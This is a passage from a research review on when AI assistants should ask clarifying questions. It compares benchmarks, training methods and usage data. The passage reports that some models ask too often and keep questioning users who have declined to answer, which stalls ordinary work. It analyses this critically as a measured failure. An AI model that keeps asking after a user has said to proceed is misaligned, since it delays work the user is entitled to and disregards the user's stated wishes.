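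Not asking also hurt Sonnet's results. It solved 96% of the original software tasks but only 79% of the incomplete versions, whether or not it could ask. On the outcome-critical ones, being able to ask raised Sonnet's success rate from 45% to 48% and GPT-5.2's from 0% to 71%, which is about how well GPT-5.2 did with complete instructions. Sonnet could have solved most of these tasks with the missing details, and the user was ready to supply them, so it asked too little.

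GPT-5.2 has the opposite problem in tool use. It asked in all but 3% of runs, so it must have asked in at least 85% of its runs on benign tasks. It solved 95% of those tasks when it couldn't ask and 85% when it could, a difference of two tasks out of 20. In software, it must have asked in at least 46% of runs on benign tasks, all of which it could solve without asking. A user whose requests are mostly complete would probably find GPT-5.2 tiresome, although it was the only model to recover much of the lost performance on software.

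A language model that judged the runs produced similar results. It flagged over-clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included a question and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It flagged under-clarification in 21% and 31% respectively, though the 31% excludes the software runs in which Flash asked nothing.

The benefit of asking also varied between domains. Sonnet asked about equally often in tool use and office work, but its success rate rose by 32 points in tool use and by 6 in office work. Agents found the office tasks hard even with complete instructions, so asking could help less. Sonnet solved 54% of the original office tasks, compared with 87% of the original tool-use ones.

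The kind of missing detail also matters. When a tool-use task lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a business term, agents solved 75% to 92% of the tasks without asking. When it lacked a goal, a constraint or a source of data, they solved 31% to 49% without asking. Only about a dozen tasks lacked background knowledge, but the difference is large. Two domains with the same number of incomplete requests could therefore need quite different asking rates.

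Each benchmark also ran on its own agent software, which may have affected how prominent the option to ask was. Some of the apparent effect of domain could come from the software.

### How long a question stays useful

The point at which a question comes too late to help also depends on the domain. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the incomplete tasks from the same collection. Without waiting for the agent to ask, they inserted a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", at a set point in the run. This separates the value of the information from the agent's ability to notice the need for it.

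They timed the message by the number of actions the agent took when it had complete instructions. If it usually needed 20 actions, a message at 10% arrived at the second action and one at 90% at the eighteenth. Other runs had complete instructions from the start or never received the missing detail. The experiment took about 6,000 runs, with up to four models per benchmark and three attempts per condition.

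The table gives success rates, counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. It is unclear what to produce when the goal is missing, or where to find the data when the input is missing.

| Domain and missing detail | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
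| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Software, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Software, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office work, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office work, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

In tool use, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and by 70% there was none left. In software, learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%.

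According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The software results contradict this, since every late message about a goal or an input led to better results than no message. Even in tool use, the clearest support for the claim comes from messages about an input sent 90% of the way through the task, where the result was 25% compared with 33%, a difference of about two of the 28 task-model combinations.

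The steep early loss in tool use is also based on few cases. The drop from 78% to 50% is a drop from 14 to 9 successes out of 18 combinations of task and model. The pattern is plausible because these tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that starts on the wrong output soon finishes it. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file but didn't name the format in the request. When the message came at 90%, every model had already finished the job in the wrong format.

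Late answers still helped in software tasks, perhaps because these tasks can run to 121 actions and an agent can often revise code it has already written. But the experiment somewhat exaggerates this benefit. In some of these tasks the agent needed only one action when it had complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at that first action and the timing made no difference.

Late answers also waste work, even when the task still succeeds. In software, when the message came at 10%, the agent had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that it wouldn't have needed with complete instructions. At 90%, the average was 10.4. These averages overstate the waste a little, because some of those actions may have helped the agent understand the task.

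Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window, but the evidence for an early window comes mainly from tool use. In office work, the success rate with a missing goal was between 8% and 12% regardless of when the clarifying message arrived, and 12% if it never did. These results can't show that halfway through an office task is too late to ask.

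The best time to ask also depends on when the agent can discover what information is missing. In a short tool-use task with a missing goal, the agent should ask within its first action or two. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, an agent that asked before exploring would miss most of what it needed to ask about, so a rule such as "ask at the start" that suits the tool-use tasks would fail there.

These sessions also give a reason to be careful with any single asking rate. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on the same office benchmark and found rates of 87%, 79% and 32%, compared with 52%, 23% and 0% in these sessions. Both studies warned the agent, in the same words, that the task might be missing critical information. They used different selections of tasks and may have run the agents differently, and together these differences changed Sonnet's rate by 56 points. Even within Pu and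 colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's rate on office work was 87% in the main comparison and 73% in a later test of prompting strategies that used the same basic agent. Comparisons between domains are therefore much safer within a study than across studies.

### A trained model on unfamiliar questions

The agents above are general-purpose models. Li and colleagues tested how a model trained specifically to ask handles a new kind of request. They gave factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ Open to the Qwen model that had learned to ask about financial tables. The model had not trained on either set, had no documents to consult, and could either answer or ask.

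The model asked for clarification less often on trivia questions than on financial requests with nothing missing. It asked on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions, compared with a false-alarm rate of 26% on the financial set.

Li and colleagues call this a "conservative and targeted clarification policy" and take it as evidence that the training doesn't cause over-asking elsewhere. But a low asking rate is a good sign only if few of the questions need clarification, which is doubtful for NQ Open. Its questions come from Natural Questions, as do those in AmbigNQ, the trivia set in which 79% of the questions are ambiguous.

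If 79% of NQ Open's questions were ambiguous, as in AmbigNQ, the model's hit rate could be at most 12%, even if it never asked about a clear question. If half were ambiguous, the limit would be 19%. AmbigNQ may well contain a higher share of ambiguous questions than NQ Open, and it defines ambiguity generously. But for the model to match its 87.3% hit rate on financial tables, no more than 11% of NQ Open's questions could be ambiguous, about a seventh of AmbigNQ's share.

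A model can still be right not to ask about an ambiguous question, especially if it can't make good use of the reply. The model's direct answers to NQ Open questions scored only 26% for overlap with the correct ones. Suppose it is right 26% of the time when it knows what the user means, and it guesses the meaning correctly 70% of the time. Asking then raises its chance of a correct answer by about 0.08, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking used in earlier examples, so it would do better to guess.

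The same reasoning doesn't explain why the model asked even less on TriviaQA. Its answers there scored 56%, and asking about an equally ambiguous request would gain about 0.17. TriviaQA may contain fewer ambiguous questions, but Li and colleagues didn't measure this.

The example clarifying questions vary in quality. For "who won oscar for best director this month", the model sensibly asked which year the user meant. In another case, it asked whether the user meant the US gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939, which seems to do little more than repeat the user's question.

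One likely reason for the drop is that ambiguity is easier to notice in the financial tables. If a request leaves out the year, the model sees two figures side by side in the table. A trivia question without any documents has no such cue, so the model has to think of the second reading by itself. Claude had a similar difficulty when it lost access to the database and resolved far fewer gaps.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model asks on these two sets, so the low rates may also have little to do with the training. A better test would give both models the questions in AmbigNQ, which are labeled for ambiguity, and measure each model's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

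## Does the asking rate suit different users?

Two people can send an assistant the same request and still need different treatment. Suppose the assistant's best guess at the meaning is right with probability *g*, the user gives a usable reply to a question with probability *r*, and the effort of dealing with the question is worth *c*. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and if no usable reply comes, the assistant falls back on its guess. Asking is then worth *r* + (1 − *r*)*g* − *c*, so it beats guessing only if

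$$r(1-g) > c$$

All three quantities depend on the user. Take the question about the first Harry Potter, with *g* at 0.7, *r* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1. Asking gains 0.27, which is more than the penalty *c*, so the assistant should ask. If the user is in a hurry and *c* is 0.3, it should guess. With *c* still at 0.1, it should also guess if the user probably can't answer, since asking gains only 0.06 when *r* is 0.2. The same is true if the user nearly always means the books, since asking gains only 0.045 when *g* is 0.95. An assistant that always asks about this request, or never does, will serve some of these users badly.

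Some of this variation doesn't show in the wording of the request. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies descriptions such as "interesting" and "original", and points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another. Two people may both want articles about tennis, one to follow the professional circuit and the other to improve their own game. People may also be unable to explain what they mean until they have seen a result, so an early question gets a poor reply even if they are willing to answer. But people in the study broadly agreed on which descriptions were vaguer, so an assistant can still get some idea from the wording of how vague a request is.

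### Users who reply badly or not at all

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested how ten models deal with six types of simulated user. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models, and paired each with a clarifying question. A language model then wrote replies in the manner of each type of user. In one case, the user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates, budget and preferred activities. The six users reply as follows:

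- *Precise*: Kyoto from 12 to 14 March, for about $800, with visits to temples.
- *Partly vague*: somewhere in Japan in early spring.
- *Off-focus*: is Japan safe to travel in right now?
- *Contradictory*: keep it cheap, or rather, forget the budget and make it fancy.
- *Factually wrong*: somewhere in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower.
- *Refusing*: just make the plan, anything is fine.

The model then has to answer or ask again. Luo and colleagues count answering as correct for the precise and refusing users, and asking as correct for the other four. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

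| Model | Precise | Partly vague | Off-focus | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 82 | 89 | 82 | 70 | 41 |
| o3 | 56 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 84 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 37 | 60 | 42 | 39 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94 | 68 | 79 | 73 | 75 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 76 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 44 |
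| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 85 | 82 | 86 | 79 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 77 | 79 | 74 | 64 | 49 |

Most models do badly with users who refuse to answer clarifying questions. After a user had declined, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did best with these users, but only because it tends to answer rather than ask, whoever the user is.

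The test's instructions probably explain part of this. They tell the model to ask if the request "remains ambiguous, underspecified, or missing essential information", and they don't cover users who decline. A refusal leaves the request as incomplete as it was, so a model that follows the instructions literally will ask again. But the refusal changes *r*, the chance of a usable reply. If *r* falls to 0.1 in the Harry Potter case, a second question gains only 0.03, well below its penalty of 0.1. A user who says "anything is fine" may also be easy to please, which makes a guess more likely to succeed.

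Reasoning about the request doesn't necessarily help. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before deciding, its score with refusing users fell from 44% to 27%, and its score with precise users fell from 48% to 13%. A model that looks for gaps in a request will usually find some. Training can also teach a model to ask too much, because many simulated users answer every reasonable question, and a model that practises only with them never learns that a user might not want to answer.

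These results seem to conflict with Luo and colleagues' main conclusion that models have a consistent bias towards answering too early. Both can be true, because a model can answer too early at first and then keep asking needlessly once the conversation contains a clarifying question. Every opening request in the benchmark is ambiguous, so the only possible mistake on the first turn is to answer. The models did this on between 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 47% (Llama 3.1 8B) of requests. Once the user has replied, models can also make the mistake of asking a needless question, and six of the ten do this more often than they miss a needed one. Claude missed a needed question about 6% of the time with the four users who needed another one, but asked needlessly about 64% of the time with the other two.

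Luo and colleagues also report that models answer too early more often as a conversation goes on. They infer this from accuracy, which falls with each turn. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, falls from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second and 56% on the third. But for all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the model's average score in the table above. We would expect this if a second decision counts as correct only when the first was correct too, and under that rule accuracy would fall even if the models never got worse. If the third turn follows the same rule, only two models clearly became less willing to ask between the second turn and the third. The share of times Llama 3.1 8B asked when it should would have fallen from about 84% to about 49%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 74% to 64%.

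Some of the labels are also debatable, because they are based on the type of user rather than on what information is still missing. The contradictory traveller may have changed their mind, yet a model that plans the fancy trip gets no credit. The precise traveller hasn't said where they are leaving from, so another question might be reasonable. The results for refusing users are easier to trust, because those users have said what they want the assistant to do.

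Luo and colleagues propose ClarifyAgent, a set of prompts that has the model track which details are filled, missing or in conflict and infer which of the six types the user is before deciding what to do next. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 71% to 88% and its score with refusing users from 44% to 82%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 58% to 88%, but its score with precise users fell from 97% to 85%.

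A model doesn't seem to need to infer the user's type to accept a refusal. When Luo and colleagues removed that step, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with refusing users (92% instead of 84%) and much lower with partly vague ones (67% instead of 86%). The step mainly keeps the model asking when people's replies are unhelpful. The test also favours ClarifyAgent, because ClarifyAgent chooses from the same six user types that were used to generate the replies. It would be useful to compare it with an ordinary prompt that has one extra line telling the model to go ahead if the user declines, but Luo and colleagues don't report that comparison.

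### Telling the assistant what a question costs

Another approach is to tell the assistant how much this user minds being asked. Berant and colleagues train a model to read two numbers in its prompt and adjust its behaviour to them. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta w$$

Here *n* is the number of clarifying questions and *w* is the number of words in the assistant's final answer. Accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompt includes the values of α, the penalty per question, and β, the penalty per word. In training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

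A question is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than 2 points when α is 2, or by more than 20 points when α is 20. Using ten extra words to cover a second reading loses 1 point at the lowest β and 50 at the highest. The same model should guess, list or ask depending on α and β.

The model learns through repeated rounds of self-training:

1. The assistant holds 192 conversations about each request with a simulated user, whose intended meaning varies. Each conversation draws its two penalties at random.
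2. The researchers discard conversations with very inaccurate answers, and those in which the simulated user ignored what the assistant said.
3. For each pair of penalties, they sort the conversations by what the assistant did. It can answer or list several answers, and it can do either with or without asking one question first. They average the reward for each of these four courses of action over the possible meanings of the request.
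4. They take the course of action with the highest average and keep the best conversation that followed it for each meaning. They fine-tune the assistant on these conversations and start again with the new model, for three rounds in all.

The averaging in the third step prevents the model from learning to rely on luck. A guess that happens to be right scores higher than a question followed by the same answer, because it avoids the penalty for asking. If the training copied the highest-scoring conversation about each request, it would often teach the model to guess. But nine pairs of penalties and four courses of action make 36 combinations, so 192 conversations leave only about five for each, and the averages are rough.

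The table compares Gemma 2 9B before and after this training on ambiguous trivia and on questions about financial tables. The untrained version's prompt included the same penalties and several examples.

| Questions and model | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, untrained | 67% | 65% | 16.2 | 33.1 |
| Trivia, trained | 40% | 26% | 19.9 | 41.3 |
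| Finance, untrained | 18% | 5% | 55.3 | 69.5 |
| Finance, trained | 43% | 21% | 65.7 | 79.5 |

Training lowered the asking rate on trivia and raised it on finance. The selectivity gap grew in both, from 2 to 14 points on trivia and from 13 to 22 on finance. Asking on 21% or 26% of clear requests may not be over-asking, because these figures are averages over all nine pairs of penalties, and a third of those pairs have no penalty for asking.

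The trained model asked fewer questions as α rose and gave shorter answers as β rose. The untrained model didn't respond sensibly to either number, and on trivia it asked more questions as the stated penalty for asking increased. Writing a user's preferences into the prompt as numbers would therefore not have worked for this model without training.

Part of the gain in accuracy probably doesn't come from asking, because the training also teaches the model to imitate good answers. On clear financial questions, an untrained model that always answered directly scored 71.5, while the trained model scored 79.5. The trained model could still make better choices, since an ideal version that knew which action would score best on average for each request earned 5 to 11 more points of reward.

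Berant and colleagues then tried penalties the model had not seen in training. Its asking rate changed smoothly between the rates it had learned for neighbouring values, so it had learned to adjust its asking to the size of the penalty rather than memorising three settings. However, the requests came from the same two datasets, and each test varied one penalty while keeping the other at its highest training value.

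The larger gap is that real users don't tell an assistant how much accuracy a question must add to be worth asking. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the penalties from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work. Until someone does, a developer has to choose the numbers, perhaps by device or through a setting. A fixed penalty is also a simplification, since the fifth question in a row is likely to annoy people more than the first. The experiments couldn't test this because they allowed only one question per conversation.

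### Practising with impatient users

M R and colleagues tried giving the model practice with users who run out of patience, in the image-description task described earlier. One version of their assistant trained with a patient simulated user, who answered every question. The other trained with an impatient one, who might stop at any point and ask for the result. If the assistant may ask *B* questions, the chance that this user has stopped by question *b* is

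$$\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

When ten questions are allowed, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth, and the chance that the next question is the last rises as the conversation goes on. The assistant doesn't know the limit, so M R and colleagues expected it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

There was no sign that training with impatient users helped the assistant deal with them. When both assistants faced impatient simulated users and had one question per missing detail, the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1% of the details and the one trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%. When the assistants chose how much to ask, the figures were 61.9% and 57.7%. These differences may be due to chance. One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the reward counted every missing detail equally. If the colour of a cup counts as much as the presence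 of a person, the assistant has little reason to ask about the person first.

The 76-person study mentioned earlier compared the patient-trained assistant with the untrained model over 456 sessions, three per person with each. M R and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered the assistant's questions one at a time. The assistant kept asking until the participant chose to stop or it reached the limit of 15 questions. It then wrote a full description, and an image model drew it.

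| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The similarity scores have a maximum of 1, and gains are measured from the participant's own first request. The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large as the other assistant's, with fewer questions and 18% less time. Both gains are small on this scale, and they don't show whether people would have been happier with the pictures. On another measure, which compares the description directly with the photograph, scores fell with both assistants, but less with the trained one.

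People also saved less effort than the drop in the number of questions suggests. Each exchange averaged about 95 words with the trained assistant and 40 with the untrained one, so participants replied less often but read and wrote more each time. For someone typing on a phone, three long exchanges might be worse than five short ones.

People answered a median of three questions per session, but they answered no more than one in at least a quarter of sessions and five or more in at least a quarter. The number depended on the assistant as well as the person. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, so a user who stops after two questions may be satisfied rather than impatient. People may also have stopped sooner because the longer questions were more tiring. An assistant that inferred α from when a user stops answering could therefore easily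 get it wrong.

The study tested new users but not a new kind of task. It also can't show whether the trained assistant would choose a suitable asking rate for each person, because the participants made that choice. Letting people end the questions whenever they like may be a simple way to handle differences in patience, as long as the assistant then does the task.

### Questions that users can answer

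The participants in that study could answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, but someone reporting a software bug may not know the answers to an assistant's questions. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined which questions such a user can answer. The study used 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, and removed some of the information from each. GPT-5 played the user and could see the complete issue. A question counted as answerable if its answer was in the complete issue but missing from the shortened one.

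Answerable questions tended to be requests for something the user could see, copy or do, such as an error message, the Python version, the output of a command, or a ten-line script that reproduces the problem. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its middleware runs, or very broad, such as a request to describe the whole architecture.

In one issue, the user complained of unwanted spaces in a PDF but left out most of the context. GPT-5 asked for a minimal project and the typesetting file it generates. It also asked whether the spaces were explicit characters or stretchable gaps that the typesetting program had added, which few people who report a bug could answer. A smaller model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output.

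That model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and writes all its questions before a separate agent starts on the code. Its reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether the questions ask for information missing from the issue, whether they are varied and specific to the issue, whether the user can answer them, and whether they seek the kinds of information most closely associated with success. A set of questions has to pass each check before it can earn credit for the next, so the model can't earn credit for answerable questions by asking for things the user has already said.

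The table shows the results on 250 incomplete issues, with the same coding agent in every row.

| Who asks | Questions per issue | Answerable questions | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, complete issue | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, and the agent solved about as many issues with its help (a difference of three out of 250). The user could answer about the same share of each model's questions, so CLARITI asked fewer answerable ones, roughly 1.1 per issue compared with 1.9 for GPT-5. It seems to have made up for this by asking for more useful information. About 26% of its questions were about the error itself, the kind most closely associated with success, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. The user also got fewer questions they couldn't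 answer, about 1.9 per issue instead of 3.2, although these still made up nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues retrained the model without the answerability reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, hardly more than with no questions at all. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. The drop is large, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with its help, so something else about the retraining probably contributed to the drop.

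CLARITI sometimes asks nothing, as it did on one issue where GPT-5 nano asked only for information the user had already given and GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. Asking nothing is right when *r* is close to zero, even if the request is missing something important. But all 250 issues were missing something, so the test can't show whether CLARITI also asks nothing when a request is complete.

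The definition of an answerable question also assumes an average user. A program's maintainer may know how its middleware runs, while a beginner may not know what a stack trace is. Real users can also look things up. They can often run a command when asked, even if its output never appeared in the original issue, so the true share of answerable questions may be higher than 37%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to model individual expertise, so the reward trains the assistant to ask maintainers and beginners the same questions.

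### What deployed assistants do

Developers' public guidance leaves much of this to the model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its defaults will not work for all users and contexts. It tells agents to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This guidance ties the decision to ask to the damage a wrong guess could do, and gives no rule for adjusting it to a user's patience or knowledge.

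Such guidance poorly predicts how often a model asks clarifying questions. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 asked them more often than any other model in Pu and colleagues' tests.

An agent also shouldn't cut every kind of question for a user who dislikes them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) presents a method for agents that can interrupt the user only a limited number of times, and it separates questions that a company's policy requires from discretionary ones. Asking a customer for an order number or for confirmation before cancelling a booking is required if the policy demands it, while asking which of several valid options the customer prefers is discretionary, however useful the answer would be. An agent can reasonably ask an impatient customer fewer questions about preferences, but skipping a required confirmation could lead to a cancellation the customer didn't want.

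The best available usage data comes from Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code. The analysis of questions covers about 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reprinted by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Both rates rise with complexity, but the rate of asking rises faster. A sensible policy would produce this pattern if complex tasks have more gaps in their instructions, but the figures don't show how many of the questions were needed or how often Claude should have asked and didn't.

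Many of these stops may not be clarifying questions in the narrow sense. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to seek diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in only 13%. Offering a choice can help the agent learn what the user wants, but it can also leave the user with a technical decision they would rather the agent made.

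The same study suggests that people want different things from an agent as they get used to it. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% with experience, according to findings reposted by CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong over checking everything in advance. Someone watching the screen might answer a question in ten seconds. If the same person has approved everything in advance and gone to lunch, the question could hold up the work for an hour, and a reversible guess would often serve them better.

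## Do gains from training carry over to new kinds of request?

Researchers who train models to ask clarifying questions often report that the gains "transfer" or "generalise", but they use these words for three different claims.

Some studies show only that a training recipe works again when it is repeated on another dataset or model. Li and colleagues trained one CIGAsk model on financial tables and a separate one on trivia. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied its recipe to models of different sizes. Such results are useful to a developer who can collect training data for each product, but they don't show transfer in the sense used here, because each model was tested on the kind of request it was trained on.

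Other studies test a trained model on new topics in a familiar format. A model that learned to ask about government services may also ask good questions about bank accounts if the conversations have the same layout and leave out the same sort of detail.

The hardest claim to establish is that a model trained to ask clarifying questions in one kind of task, such as database queries, also asks them well in another, such as software repair.

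The table sorts the main results by claim. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the untrained model and the second for the trained one. A dash means no rate is available, usually because every request in the test was missing something. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) reports accuracy and F1, and the rates in its rows are calculated from those scores.

| Claim | Source | Trained on | Tested on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Result |
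|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe works again | Trinh and colleagues | Databases, and separately code | New tasks in the same domain | – | – | Better questions, more tasks passed |
| New topic | *A Small Model Asks Better* | Wikipedia, cloud software, finance, government | Banking | 8% → 87% | 21% → 5% | Large gain |
| New topic | *A Small Model Asks Better* | The same | Telecoms | 10% → 83% | 23% → 6% | Large gain |
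| New topic | *When and What to Ask* | Maths and medicine | Science, mixed reasoning | – | – | More gaps resolved |
| New task | Trinh and colleagues | Databases or code | The other domain | – | – | Smaller gains |
| New task | Yang and colleagues | IN3, instructions for agents | Synthetic everyday requests | 67% → 75% | 47% → 27% | Clear gain |
| New task | Yang and colleagues | IN3 | General questions | 56% → 57% | 47% → 45% | No clear change |
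| New task | *When and What to Ask* | Maths and medicine | IN3 | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% | More asking, less selective |

### New examples from the same source

Wang and colleagues took school maths problems and removed one number from each. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price and the customer wants 16 glasses, but the full price is missing, so a model should ask for it. The smallest model they trained, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 2 of 1,368 such problems with a simulated user's help before training and 1,012 after.

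Unlike most of the recipes described earlier, this one trains the model on complete problems as well as incomplete ones, and the model loses 0.5 for an unnecessary question about a complete problem. But the test problems came from the same process as the training problems. A model can also find what is missing from a word problem by trying to do the calculation, which it can't do with a request to plan a holiday. Wang and colleagues say that their method also generalises to unanswerable questions unlike those in training.

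In *AQUA*, Jang and Kim (2026) trained two small models to choose between answering a question about a photograph directly, listing two or three possible answers, and asking which object the user means. Before training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, asked in fewer than 1% of the cases where it should have. Jang and Kim report that their trained models choose the right response more often than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

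The training and test photographs all come from the COCO collection and are labelled by the same rule, which scores each object by its size and its distance from the centre of the picture. When a question uses a vague word such as "this", the model should answer if one object stands out, list the options if two or three do, and ask a clarifying question if five or more do. A model could therefore score well by spotting the vague word and counting the large objects. The same trick would work on new photographs labelled the same way, so success on them wouldn't show that the model had learned to judge ambiguity.

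People don't always follow the rule either. Jang and Kim asked three people to choose the best type of response to each of 200 test questions. The majority agreed with the label on 98 of the 100 questions labeled for a direct answer, but on only 64 of the 100 labeled for a list or a clarifying question.

### New topics in a familiar format

*A Small Model Asks Better* reports the strongest result for new topics and also measures false alarms. It trains small models for assistants that look up documents during a conversation. In one example, the assistant has recommended two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", so the assistant should ask which one.

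The training data also include hard negatives, which look ambiguous but can be resolved from the context. For example, a user who has already said that they work in the Northeast division might ask when the services of "this division" are available. Of the 3,509 training examples, 967 are ambiguous, 742 are hard negatives and 1,800 are plainly clear.

The study tested one of its trained models, Granite-4.0-micro, on 230 conversations about banking and 235 about telecoms. The table separates false alarms on plainly clear requests from those on hard negatives.

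| Model and topic | Hit rate | False alarms, plainly clear | False alarms, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, original topics | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| Trained, banking | 87.3% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| Trained, telecoms | 82.5% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Untrained, banking | 7.6% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| Untrained, telecoms | 10.0% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, banking | 86.1% | 32.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, telecoms | 82.5% | 32.5% | 61.3% |

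The trained model did about as well on the new topics as on the old ones. Each new topic had 72 to 80 examples, so the small differences between topics could be chance, but the improvement over the untrained model is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, found about as many of the ambiguous requests as the trained model did, but it asked about most of the hard negatives.

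Banking wasn't entirely new, since one of the four training topics was finance. More importantly, the researchers built the new test sets with the same procedure as the training data, so the model could also benefit from patterns the procedure created. For many of the ambiguous examples with documents, they added a deliberately ambiguous question to the end of an existing conversation. About a quarter of these questions changed the subject, while the plainly clear examples were ordinary questions from existing conversations. A model could therefore partly tell the two apart by noticing that a question didn't fit the conversation.

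The scores on the original topics are a reason to take this possibility seriously. On examples with documents, the model later given the banking test classified 99% correctly, and a second trained model classified all 196 correctly. On examples without documents, which include the hard negatives, the two models scored 86% and 93%. No untrained model scored above 82% with documents, even though documents make competing readings easier to see.

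The model may also have learned the researchers' labelling convention. When a user asks "What's the cancellation policy?" after discussing several products, the study labels the question clear because it could apply to all of them. But a user with one product in mind would welcome a clarifying question. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions about ambiguity but no training examples, so some of its false alarms may come from a different standard for what counts as clear.

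The quality of the questions carried over less consistently. One measure combines precision and recall to compare the options offered in a clarifying question with the options that fit. By this measure, the trained model scored about 90% on the original topics, 89% on telecoms and 82% on banking. GPT-4o scored 90% on banking, although it recognised only 42 of the 79 ambiguous requests there, compared with 69 for the trained model.

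On the original topics, training with hard negatives made the model much better at choosing when to ask. Without them, it asked clarifying questions on 97.1% of ambiguous requests but also on 64.6% of hard negatives, a gap of 33 points. With them, the gap was 72 points. The study didn't repeat this comparison on banking or telecoms, so it doesn't show whether hard negatives also help on new topics.

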